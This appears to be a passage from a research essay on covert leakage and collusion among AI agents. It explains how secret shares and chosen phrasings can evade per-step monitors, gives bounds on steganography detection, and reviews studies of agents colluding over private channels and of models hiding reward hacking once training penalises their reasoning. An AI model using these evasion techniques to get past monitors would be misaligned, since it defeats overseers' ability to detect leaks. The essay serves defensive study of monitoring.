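Here X is the secret, and adding Z means subtracting the first share. If the first share is uniformly random, H(Z) is log₂ 11 and nothing leaks. If the sender only chooses between two values, H(Z) is 1 bit, and the second share alone reveals 2.46 of the 3.46 bits. Language models are bad at choosing at random, as the near-identical number lists that Bhardwaj and colleagues got from Qwen3-8B show. Individual shares that a model generates without running code would therefore probably leak something, though only to someone who knows which values the model tends to choose. An agent that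 can run code can use a proper random number generator.

### Why judging each step alone fails

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the secret is in such an exchange. For a secret S and steps Y₁ to Yₜ,

I(S; Y₁, …, Yₜ) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(S; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁).

Each term is the average drop in a reader's uncertainty from seeing one more step, given all the earlier ones, and the drops add up to the total. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) proves the rule and gives an example that fits the board memo. An agent tosses a fair coin and sends the result. It then sends the same result again if there will be no sale, and the opposite result if there will be one. Each message on its own is a fair coin toss, but a reader who compares the two learns whether there will be a sale.

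A monitor that judges steps one at a time has access only to I(S; Y₁), I(S; Y₂) and so on, without the conditions. For the 128-bit key, sent in two steps, the difference is large:

| How the key is sent | Bits in step 1 alone | Bits in step 2 alone | Bits that step 2 adds to step 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, then repeated | 128 | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| Two plain halves | 64 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
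| Two secret shares | 0 | 0 | 128 | 128 |

Passive repetition is easy to detect because every step contains the full key, so a monitor can find it by inspecting any one of them. When the key is split into two shares, the leak can't be attributed to either step alone. A monitor that reads the messages in order attributes all 128 bits to whichever message it reads second, so reversing the order changes which message appears to leak the key.

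A more capable judge doesn't help, because nothing computed from a message can contain more information about the secret than the message itself. This is the data processing inequality, which Tulsiani also proves. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate for any guess. If a secret has eleven equally likely values, a judge who has one share will guess wrong at least ten times in eleven on average, the same as someone who has read nothing.

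A judge that reads single messages could flag a share as suspicious without knowing the secret, but only if innocent messages look different. If agents also send uniformly random numbers for ordinary reasons, a share has exactly the same distribution as those numbers, and any such judge will flag both equally often.

Removing a message stops a leak only if the recipient needs that message to recover the secret. Shamir designed his scheme to survive accidents. If any k pieces are enough to recover the secret and there are n = 2k − 1 pieces, the secret can still be recovered after any k − 1 are lost. When any two of three pieces reveal the secret, a filter that catches only one does not stop the leak.

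### Do limits on each agent keep the total small?

Asif and Amiri ask this about agents that work in sequence. Agent i receives the previous agent's output and has a secret Sᵢ of its own, and an observer sees only the last output, Oₘ. The secrets are independent of one another, and later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the outputs they receive. Each agent keeps what its output reveals about its own secret within a limit, I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. Their theorem is that

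I(Oₘ; S₁, …, Sₘ) ≤ 2ᵐ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᵐ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₘ.

With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits, although the limits add up to only 0.5 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage amplifies along the pipeline and that the early agents matter most, since the first agent's limit is multiplied by sixteen in the bound.

The proof uses the chain rule to split the total into one term per secret. By the data processing inequality, later agents can't restore information about a secret that its owner's output has lost. However, as with secret shares, an output that mixes two secrets can reveal more about one of them to someone who already knows the other. Asif and Amiri show that this extra amount is no larger than what the previous output revealed about the earlier secrets. Each stage therefore at most doubles the running total and then adds its own limit.

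The doubling comes from the way they do the accounting. Apply the chain rule in the other order, and what agent i's output reveals about all the secrets so far is the sum of two parts:

I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ) = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Sᵢ).

The limit caps the first part at εᵢ. The second part is at most what the previous output already revealed, as Asif and Amiri prove in their own lemma. So each agent adds at most εᵢ, and the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ, or 0.5 bits in the example. Under their assumptions, limits on each agent do control the total, and there is no reason to think early agents matter more.

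But deliberately dividing a secret breaks those assumptions, because the same secret influences several steps and the reader sees more than the last one. In the two-share example, each step meets a leakage limit of zero, but the reader gets 3.46 bits from the two together. No bound that depends only on what each step reveals alone can cover this case. Steps that reveal nothing alone can reveal a secret together, so Asif and Amiri are right that privacy has to be a property of the whole system, although their theorem leaves out this reason.

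Their remedy is to train the agents to leak less. They add a penalty to the usual measure of task error:

total loss = task loss + β₁I(O₁; S₁) + … + βₘI(Oₘ; Sₘ),

where each β sets how much privacy counts for that agent. Training alternates between improving the neural networks that estimate the mutual information and adjusting the agents to lower the estimates.

The experiments used pipelines of two to five small open-weight models. When the largest model, LLaMA-7B, answered medical exam questions in a two-agent pipeline, the penalty cut the average estimated leakage per agent from 0.49 to 0.06. The failure rate of an attacker trying to infer the sensitive information rose from 42% to 81%, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 95% to 89%. With five agents, leakage fell from 1.05 to 0.14, the attacker's failure rate rose from 21% to 70%, and accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. Results on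 the financial questions were similar.

This is a sizeable improvement with a moderate drawback, but some of the interpretation goes too far. Asif and Amiri present the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 as the amplification their theorem predicts, but the theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets, while these figures average what each agent's output reveals about its own secret. The sensitive information in the medical and financial tests also consisted of things like encoded private prompts and internal routing states, which are quite different from a patient's diagnosis.

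A third benchmark, PrivacyLens, tests whether agents respect privacy norms when they act. Asif and Amiri report that overall success on it improved by more than a factor of ten in most settings. They define overall success as the attacker's failure rate times the rate of helpful actions. For the untreated two-agent Qwen-2B pipeline, that is 0.39 × 0.90 = 0.35, but they report 0.12. The penalised pipeline's reported 0.65 does match the formula, so the true improvement for this pipeline was slightly less than twofold.

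The penalty is computed on one output at a time, so agents that sent a secret in perfect shares would incur no penalty. The estimates can also be too low when the estimating network misses a pattern, and training pushes the agents toward outputs where this happens.

### Harmless facts that combine

Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish between inference, where one answer lets a reader deduce something the agent didn't state, and composition, where the reader needs two or more answers to do so. They judge that controls on single steps address composition less than any other outcome.

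*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) presents test scenarios built around such combinations and gives the example of a customer called John. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a log of purchases by customer number, and a third has insurance claims. Their combined data show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and so is probably checking himself for heart trouble.

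The customer number in this example works much like the random share. A list of names and arbitrary numbers reveals nothing about anyone's health, and a purchase log without names reveals almost nothing about John in particular. Ordinary data can therefore come close to perfect secret sharing without anyone intending it.

Other harmless facts each reveal part of the answer. Singling out one person among 248 million takes about 27.9 bits. A five-digit US postal code supplies at most 16.6 bits, a date of birth about 15 and gender 1, so no single one can identify everyone, but the three together can be enough. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports Sweeney's finding that this combination was probably unique for 87% of the US population. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* found 63% using the 2000 census.

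Security agencies met this problem long before there were language models. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, describes an organisation whose specialty, the Russian language, is confidential. The unclassified record gives its specialty only as "language" and includes its real phone number. Anyone can use the phone book to find which employees have that number, look up what they studied, and infer the secret from unclassified facts alone.

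The article also proposes that the database check each protected relationship, such as the one between an organisation and its specialty, for a second route through the tables that has a lower classification. If the record released to the public supplies a link in that route, the design is unsafe. The check examines the structure of the tables before anyone queries them, and it could be applied to agents that query databases. It can't cover what a reader knows from elsewhere, and a design that passes may still allow other kinds of inference.

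Language models have made it much cheaper to piece scattered clues together. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their identity are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, so the 67% won't carry over to everyone. But the clues were ordinary remarks about jobs, places and interests, and none of them would have looked like part of a secret.

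### Aren't random-looking shares suspicious?

Secret sharing can still be conspicuous, because shares look like random noise and somebody has to put them back together. For some secrets, this gives a monitor a good deal of evidence.

A share of a random 128-bit key is also a random 128-bit string. A scanner such as Yelp's, which flags strings that look random, should flag the share about as often as it would flag the key. The usefulness of that alarm depends on how many random strings the agents normally write. A random string would be unusual in a pipeline that drafts holiday schedules, but software projects are full of checksums, session numbers and version identifiers, so an alarm there is weak evidence of a secret being shared unless something else supports it.

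A monitor that sees both strings and has a list of registered secrets can do better by checking whether the strings combine into a listed secret, though it has to try the right way of combining them. For a 128-bit key, a match is practically proof, since unrelated strings would match by chance once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. A match is weaker evidence for smaller secrets, because one in eleven pairs of unrelated numbers would match the secret with eleven values, and half would match a yes-or-no secret.

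Shamir's paper also illustrates reassembly with a firm whose cheques need three executives' approval. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the signing key. A device reads any three cards, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy, so the full key exists briefly inside the device. If the coder sends shares to the executor, which then logs in to the database, the whole key has to appear in a program or a tool call that the company can watch. If the shares go to the contractor, reassembly happens on the contractor's computer, and the company sees nothing until someone uses the key.

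The sending side also leaves some evidence. Whoever computes the shares must have had access to the secret, and if an agent uses a program to get its random numbers, the log will show a tool call. Neither proves wrongdoing by itself, because the coder has good reasons to read the key and run programs.

So the objection is strongest against shares of long secrets that agents reassemble within the monitored system. Plain fragments are easier to catch because each one matches part of a registered secret, and PRISM's final check against hashed fragments is an attempt to catch them this way. The objection has almost no force against harmless facts, because they don't look random and the reader may never write the conclusion down.

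It is also weak against shares of very short secrets. A share of the board's decision is a single random bit, which the coder can send by choosing between two ordinary phrasings.

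## How much can be hidden in messages that look ordinary?

A choice between two phrasings carries one bit, and a page of ordinary text contains dozens of such choices. Long before language models existed, computer security researchers asked how much information a program could leak this way and how much of it an observer would notice.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure none of the data reaches the program's owner. Leaks are harder to deal with than poor work because they usually leave no evidence, whereas a program that works badly produces wrong outputs.

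Some of the leaks that Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. A less obvious one is to encode data in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to receive. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which another program on the same machine can observe. Lampson noted that any such effect on the machine, however small, can carry data reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

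He estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. The number depends on how many different bills are possible. If the amount can be any whole number of dollars from 1,001 to 1,128, there are 128 possible bills, which can carry 7 bits. Allowing only eight amounts reduces this to 3 bits, and fixing the price reduces it to zero.

Lampson's full solution, which he called masking, lets the customer determine everything the program sends out. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the other side can only accept it or refuse the job. Companies already handle purchase orders in much the same way. Where masking would take too many resources, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity (the most it can carry) and accepting some leakage.

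Masking is very hard to apply to language model agents. The company would have to determine every word of the coder's report, which would leave the coder nothing to write. It could instead restrict the report's form, for example to one of four status codes, which would carry at most 2 bits. One such report could still reveal whether the owners will sell.

(Lampson kept the term "covert channel" for things like the load on the computer, which nobody intended to carry information at all, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel. Later writers use the term for data hidden in the bill as well.)

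### The prisoners and the warden

In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons traces another version of the problem to an arms control plan. In 1978, the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side needed the answers to carry digital signatures that it could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, found that these signatures could also carry hidden information.

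Ten hidden bits are enough to single out one silo in 1,000. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) explains that the American plan was to keep moving the missiles around, which would have been pointless if their locations leaked. The National Security Agency apparently thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, and Simmons says this was because it cost too much. Some details are uncertain, and ScienceBlogs mentions a reader who suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with another missile.

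Simmons described the general problem in 1984 through a story about two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through the warden's messengers, and the warden reads every message. He lets them write because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged message. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on a way to authenticate what they receive.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) summarises how the prisoners can hide a message in the authentication. If each message includes r bits that prove who wrote it, they can use l of those bits for the hidden message, which leaves r − l for authentication and doesn't affect the open text. With 16 authentication bits, a random forgery passes one time in 65,536. If the prisoners use six of them for the hidden message, a forgery passes one time in 1,024. Simmons also showed that,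 under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

The warden reads each message in full and understands it, which is all the access that someone monitoring agents could ask for. He misses the hidden bits because they are in a part of the message that he expects to look random, not in its meaning. In an agent's report, the equivalent is any choice of wording that the task leaves open.

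### How different do hidden messages look?

A warden who can't decode a hidden message may still notice that the prisoners write strangely. Christian Cachin turned this into the standard definition of security for hidden messages. Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the message x, and S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The relative entropy between the two distributions is

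D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. On Cachin's definition, a hiding scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero, and ε-secure if D is at most ε.

Suppose innocent reports use phrasing A half the time and phrasing B the other half. The coder writes A if the owners will sell and B if they won't. If the chance of a sale is 50%, the coder's report has the same distribution as an innocent one, so D is zero even though the contractor learns the full bit. If the chance is only 10%, the coder writes A with a probability of 10% instead of 50%, and D rises to 0.74 bits. Security in this sense measures how well the hidden message fits the innocent pattern, not how much the message reveals.

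Relative entropy limits what any detector can achieve. A detector sorts messages into two piles, those it flags and those it passes, and sorting can't increase the relative entropy between the two kinds of sender. If the detector never flags an innocent message, all the innocent messages end up in the passed pile, together with the share β of hidden messages that it misses. The relative entropy after sorting is then log₂(1/β), so

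log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, which means β ≥ 2^(−ε).

At 0.01 bits per message, the detector misses at least 2^(−0.01), or 99.3%, of single messages. Tolerating some false alarms doesn't help much. With false alarms on a share α of innocent messages, the general form of the bound is

α log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

For α = 5% and the same ε, the detector can catch at most about 8% of hidden messages, which is little better than flagging one message in twenty at random.

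Examining many messages together can make detection easier. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so 1,000 of them give 10 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. This is only a lower bound, and the true miss rate can be far higher.

For example, a coder who uses phrasing A in 56% of its reports instead of 50% departs from the innocent pattern by about 0.01 bits per report. A detector that allows no false alarms will never catch this coder, even after a million reports, because an innocent agent could produce any sequence of As and Bs by chance. A detector that flags every agent using A more than 526 times in 1,000 reports would catch about 98% of coders like this one, while wrongly flagging about 5% of innocent agents. But whoever builds it must know to count phrasing A and know that innocent agents use it 50% of the time. If innocent agents might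 use it anywhere between 45% and 57% of the time, the count can't distinguish them from the coder.

The bound for 1,000 messages also assumes that they are independent. If the coder reports on the same sale ten times and sticks to its phrasing, each report looks innocent by itself, but an agent that chose at random would use the same phrasing in all ten only 0.2% of the time. Repetition can therefore expose a message that is perfectly hidden the first time. (Real agents have habits, of course, and may repeat a phrase for no reason.)

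A sender who hides imperfectly can also safely hide less in each message as the exchange grows longer. In the example, halving the coder's deviation, from 56% to 53%, reduces the relative entropy per report to about a quarter. A sender with four times as many reports can therefore keep the total relative entropy the same by halving the deviation in each one, but this only doubles the overall signal. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves more generally that the amount an imperfect scheme can hide safely grows only with the square root of the amount of innocent material. Under a perfect scheme, it grows in proportion to that material. The proof assumes that each piece of innocent material depends on earlier pieces in a simple, stable way, and that the sender's changes are independent of one another, so it may not apply to agents.

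If it does, it protects long secrets far better than short ones. Suppose an agent can safely hide one bit in 100 messages. To hide the 128-bit key equally well, it would need 128² times as many messages, or about 1.6 million.

### What does an innocent message look like?

All these calculations assume that the distribution of innocent material is known. In practice, the square root law applies because neither the warden nor the sender fully knows what innocent material looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the problem is circular for the reasoning that language models write out, because a defender needs a sample of innocent text to detect hidden content, but has to remove text with hidden content to collect that sample. Normal text also varies a good deal between models and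 training methods, so a sample from one model may be a poor guide to another.

Developers therefore tend to resort to asking whether another model finds a text odd or illegible. Anwar and colleagues point out that this check can miss a well-hidden message that looks completely normal, and can flag odd text that is harmless. They show a passage of strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording was an attempt at encoding or just a quirk.

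A defender could run the coder many times on jobs that involve no secrets and record how it usually writes. This would help with a fixed, repetitive task. But an agent's wording depends on its instructions, the conversation so far and the version of the model, so the record would soon be out of date. With 1,000 messages, an error of a few percentage points in the estimate of how often the coder uses a given wording when it has nothing to hide is enough to produce a false accusation or hide a real signal.

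A sender who controls a language model's decoding can be better informed than the defender, because they can read the probability of every token the model might write. Nobody can do the same for every possible photograph. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites published schemes that make messages with hidden content statistically identical to ordinary ones, provided that the two sides share a secret key and the receiver can at least partly model the sender's output. These requirements are demanding for an agent that only writes text and never sees its own probabilities, but less so for an attacker who runs the model.

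### Does limiting the bits limit the harm?

If detection is unreliable, Lampson's fallback of limiting capacity could still help, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a hidden message. Schroeder de Witt argues that this can fail too when the sender and receiver can reason about each other.

Suppose the program that writes the bill in Lampson's example is so complicated that the customer can neither inspect it nor work out the correct amount. The customer can then be sure only that the leak is no larger than the channel's capacity per bill multiplied by the number of bills. If the program has no aims of its own, a small leak will probably be harmless, because there is no reason for it to contain the customer's most sensitive data. A program that leaked ten random bits from a megabyte of company files would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of including a particular bit, such as the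 one that records the decision to sell.

Strategic agents choose which fact to send instead of picking one at random. Schroeder de Witt assumes that the program and its owner share enough knowledge of the world to settle on the same fact without discussing it. Such a fact is a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the other to find it obvious. In a customer's financial records, the Schelling point might be whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. Both sides already know which question the message answers, so the channel has to carry only the answer, and in the extreme case a single bit is enough to do all the harm.

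The same limit affects the two secrets in the software pipeline very differently. The table assumes that a sale has a 50% chance of happening and that the coder uses the whole allowance on one secret.

| Total bits that can leak | Uncertainty left about the key | Best possible chance of guessing right about the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118 bits | 100% |
| 1 | 127 bits | 100% |
| 0.5 | 127.5 bits | 89% |
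| 0.1 | 127.9 bits | 68% |

A ten-bit limit keeps the key safe enough for any purpose but does nothing to protect the sale.

Security researchers noticed part of this decades ago. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that takes 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on. Capacity is defined as a long-run rate, and this channel's capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units of time. If a unit is one second, the one-bit answer about the sale takes one second and the 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ − 1 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed that, besides capacity, designers state how long a message they would tolerate, how quickly it could get out and how accurately.

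Researchers already had ways to weigh a leak by its value to an adversary, but they fixed those values in advance. Schroeder de Witt considers strategic agents, which can look through the data and decide for themselves which small fact would do the most harm if sent. Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as compression, with shared knowledge acting as a codebook, but argues that the danger lies in what the agents choose to keep.

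### When a limit on bits is enough

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm if any one of three conditions holds:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the two sides lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

Passive leakage meets the first condition, because a model that merely repeats its context does not select sentences for the damage they would do. But a defender can rarely be sure that an agent is not acting strategically, especially if an outsider may have given it instructions.

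The third condition is the easiest to check, but it is too weak as stated, because a leak smaller than the secret's entropy can still reveal too much. If 127 bits of a 128-bit key leak, a thief has only two keys left to try. If the sale is as likely as not, its entropy is one bit, and a leak of half a bit can still let the contractor guess correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a better standard, requiring the channel to carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact. The limit also has to cover all messages together, so someone must keep a running total of how much information each agent could have sent.

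In one sense, fewer bits always mean less harm. Suppose the contractor is about to receive one of two possible messages. The contractor could instead guess the message by tossing a coin and act on the guess, which would be right half the time. So the real message can at most double the contractor's expected gain, as long as acting on a wrong guess loses the contractor nothing. By the same reasoning, b bits can multiply the expected gain by at most 2ᵇ. For example, one bit of help can raise a thief's chance of guessing a password from one in a million to at most two in a million.

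This gives little protection in the case of the sale, because doubling a 50% chance gives certainty. The condition about wrong guesses also often doesn't hold. Someone who trades shares on a coin toss expects to gain nothing, since the losses cancel out the profits. Knowing about the sale lets them expect a profit, which can't be expressed as a multiple of their original expected gain because that was zero.

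The key is different because any small fact about it is of little use. Every evenly balanced yes-or-no question about a random key halves the number of candidates, so an agent gains nothing by choosing its question cleverly. This protection is weaker for passwords that people make up, which have far less entropy, and it doesn't cover facts about how the company uses the key. For example, a thief with an old copy can learn from a single bit whether it still works.

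### How much do the agents have to share?

The second condition needs more care, because two agents have to agree on both which fact the message is about and which wording stands for which answer. Schroeder de Witt's argument deals mainly with the choice of fact. If the contractor knows that the coder's phrasing depends on the sale but not which phrasing means yes, the first report tells the contractor nothing about the sale.

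Without prior agreement on which fact to send, the coder can still identify one of a thousand candidates with ten bits. If the coder and the contractor already expect the same fact to be sent, they save those ten bits, which matters a great deal under a limit of one bit and hardly at all under a limit of fifty. They may have no such shared expectation, for instance if the contractor doesn't suspect that the company might be for sale and isn't looking for a signal.

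Agreeing on the wording seems harder without a prior arrangement. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settle on the same obvious options in coordination games, but calls the evidence that agents can independently arrive at compatible hiding schemes preliminary. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) later found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of models can form a shared convention just from feedback on whether the receiver guessed right. Other models failed to do so, and a receiver without the history did little better than chance. The assumption is therefore plausible for capable agents that work together repeatedly, but much less certain for two agents that exchange a single message and have never dealt with each other before.

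### Do better monitors offset better agents?

Schroeder de Witt expects improvements in models to help the agents more than the monitors that developers build from those models. Better monitors are mainly better at reading messages, testing suspects and reducing the capacity for hidden messages, and agents can counter each of these. They can obscure their meaning. They can authenticate each other, as Simmons's prisoners did, so that an overseer who pretends to be an accomplice gets no reply. They can also use whatever capacity is left to send the most harmful fact.

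This is an argument without experiments, and it is strongest when hiding is perfect. If messages with hidden content have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, they contain no evidence of the hiding, and a more intelligent monitor that only reads the messages will do no better. An agent comes close to this case when it sends a single bit once, through a choice that could have gone either way.

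A longer secret is harder to hide, because an agent that imitates the innocent pattern imperfectly gives a monitor more evidence with each message. A monitor with a better idea of what to count needs fewer messages to notice. The proofs that hidden messages can be undetectable also cover only monitors that read messages without changing them. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that none of the schemes comes with a principled guarantee against a monitor that deliberately alters messages in transit. However, agents might get around this by resending what was lost, and altering messages can make them less useful for their proper purpose.

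The comparison also leaves out what defenders can do before any message exists. Like Lampson's customer, they decide what a program may read, what it may remember and what form its output takes. Strict limits might hinder more capable agents less, if those agents can do the same job with less data and a narrower output format. In the software pipeline, the researcher was looking for a configuration file and did not need to open the board memo.

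## Do current agents conceal or collude without being told to?

The coder in the software pipeline could signal the board's decision through its choice of phrasing, but it may never do so. Research on this falls into four grades of evidence, which are easy to confuse:

| Grade of evidence | What the researchers do | What a positive result would show about the coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Set up or reward a hidden signal | It is able to signal the contractor secretly |
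| Behaviour under instruction | Tell agents to collude or conceal | It will do so if an attacker tells it to |
| Unprompted behaviour in a test | Create an opportunity and give no such instruction | It sometimes does so in a situation that researchers built |
| Behaviour in deployment | Examine agents that do real work | It does so in ordinary use |

Agents can't conceal or collude without the capability to do so, but having that capability is little evidence of how often they use it. Dineen and colleagues saw some frontier agents improvise covert channels. This finding falls between evidence of capability and evidence of unprompted behaviour, because the tests rewarded successful signalling even though the instructions forbade disclosure.

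### Colosseum's cooperative tasks

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compare behaviour under instruction with unprompted behaviour. They released the study in February 2026 and have since revised it. Their agents work in teams that should maximise one shared score, on three tasks:

- In the Jira task, named after a program for tracking software work, each agent represents an engineer and claims at most one job. The team gains points for finished and high-priority jobs, and loses points for effort and for two agents claiming the same job.
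- In the hospital task, department agents schedule patients over a week, while a "provisioner" agent hands out shared supplies.
- In the meeting task, agents with partly private calendars choose times that let as many people as possible attend.

The agents first exchange messages and then act. Nakamura and colleagues define collusion as coordination by some of the agents that steers the team away from its shared objective. They measure it in two ways. For messages, GPT-5.4 reads the conversation and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, they calculate each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed:

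regret = best reward the agent could have got, given what the others did − reward it got.

The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's. If the two coalition members each have a regret of 1 point and the others each have a regret of 4, the advantage is 3.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. In the control condition, all agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. In the prompted condition, those two agents were also told to maximise their combined reward.

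| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a private channel, because 11 of the 19 models' advantages rose in the unprompted condition. This is too strong, since the count includes any rise, however small. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. With the instruction, 15 rose. The chance of 15 or more rising if there were no effect is only about 1%, so the effect of the instruction is much more convincing.

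Their statistical tests also show that the private channel changed what agents wrote, but provide no good evidence that it changed their actions. Averaged over the models, the channel alone raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

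GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the task instead of ten, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it already showed a large effect, so they rightly call the result exploratory.

The change in the messages is also less alarming than it sounds. On one of the three rating scales, a 1 means "very weak hints of collusion" and a 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a half-point change is small. In an unprompted message that Nakamura and colleagues print, one agent tells the other which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is what the team needs. A judge may find the same conversation more suspicious when two agents have it in private. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having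 more room to talk. Testing an extra channel that everyone could read would have helped separate the two.

### Planning to collude and doing it

Even agents instructed to collude often made plans in their messages and then chose actions that didn't carry them out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper." In one test, two of six Kimi K2 agents formed a coalition. To check whether the other agents had simply claimed the best jobs first, Nakamura and colleagues let the colluders choose first. This barely helped, and the colluders passed over better options that were still available.

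Models whose messages became more collusive, according to the ratings, did not gain a larger advantage. The correlation was −0.14 with the instruction and −0.24 without it. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with only 19 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Telling the colluders simply to maximise their combined reward gave them a larger advantage than encouraging them to deceive the others.

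Colluders did better when one of them controlled something the others needed. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves without lowering the team's overall score. Coalitions that included the provisioner did this well, with a regret of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for coalitions made up only of departments. The team's overall result stayed close to normal in both cases, so someone who checked only that result would probably not have noticed the collusion.

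Reading the private messages was an effective defence. In 40 pairs of runs with colluding GPT-5.4 mini agents, a second copy of the model acted as an auditor, reading the private channel and reporting any collusion it found to the public one. The coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But these agents colluded in plain language, which the auditor could read. It was also instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which job, so it would probably flag harmless planning as well.

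Colosseum gives fairly strong evidence about how agents behave under instruction, but weak evidence about unprompted collusion. It doesn't test whether agents leak secrets or disguise their messages. The researchers supplied the private channel, and the agents had no rule against sharing what they knew. The tasks are also short, with one round of decisions at the end, so a coalition has little time to develop.

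### Concealment that training produces

An agent can conceal something without a partner. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning.

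Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), includes an analysis of a small training run. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model, so these figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

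If the telltale features track the number of hacks, the number that the model discussed openly fell by only about 10%, not 61%. Suppose the model used 100 hacks at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If hacks became 26% more common, it used 126 at the end and mentioned 80. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only hacking-related words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

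Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from comparing two runs.

The result shows concealment but doesn't show communication between agents. The penalty lowered the scores of outputs that mentioned a hack, so training favoured outputs that didn't mention it. The developer learns less, but this run had no secret to pass on and no recipient. Similarly, if the coder stopped mentioning in its notes that it had read the board memo, the company would lose a warning sign, but the contractor would still know nothing about the sale.

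That lost warning sign still matters for covert coordination, because a plan to signal the contractor might otherwise show up in the coder's reasoning. Similar accidents have affected released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function during training. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure creates the same kind of pressure, but it doesn't establish that these models learned to hide anything.

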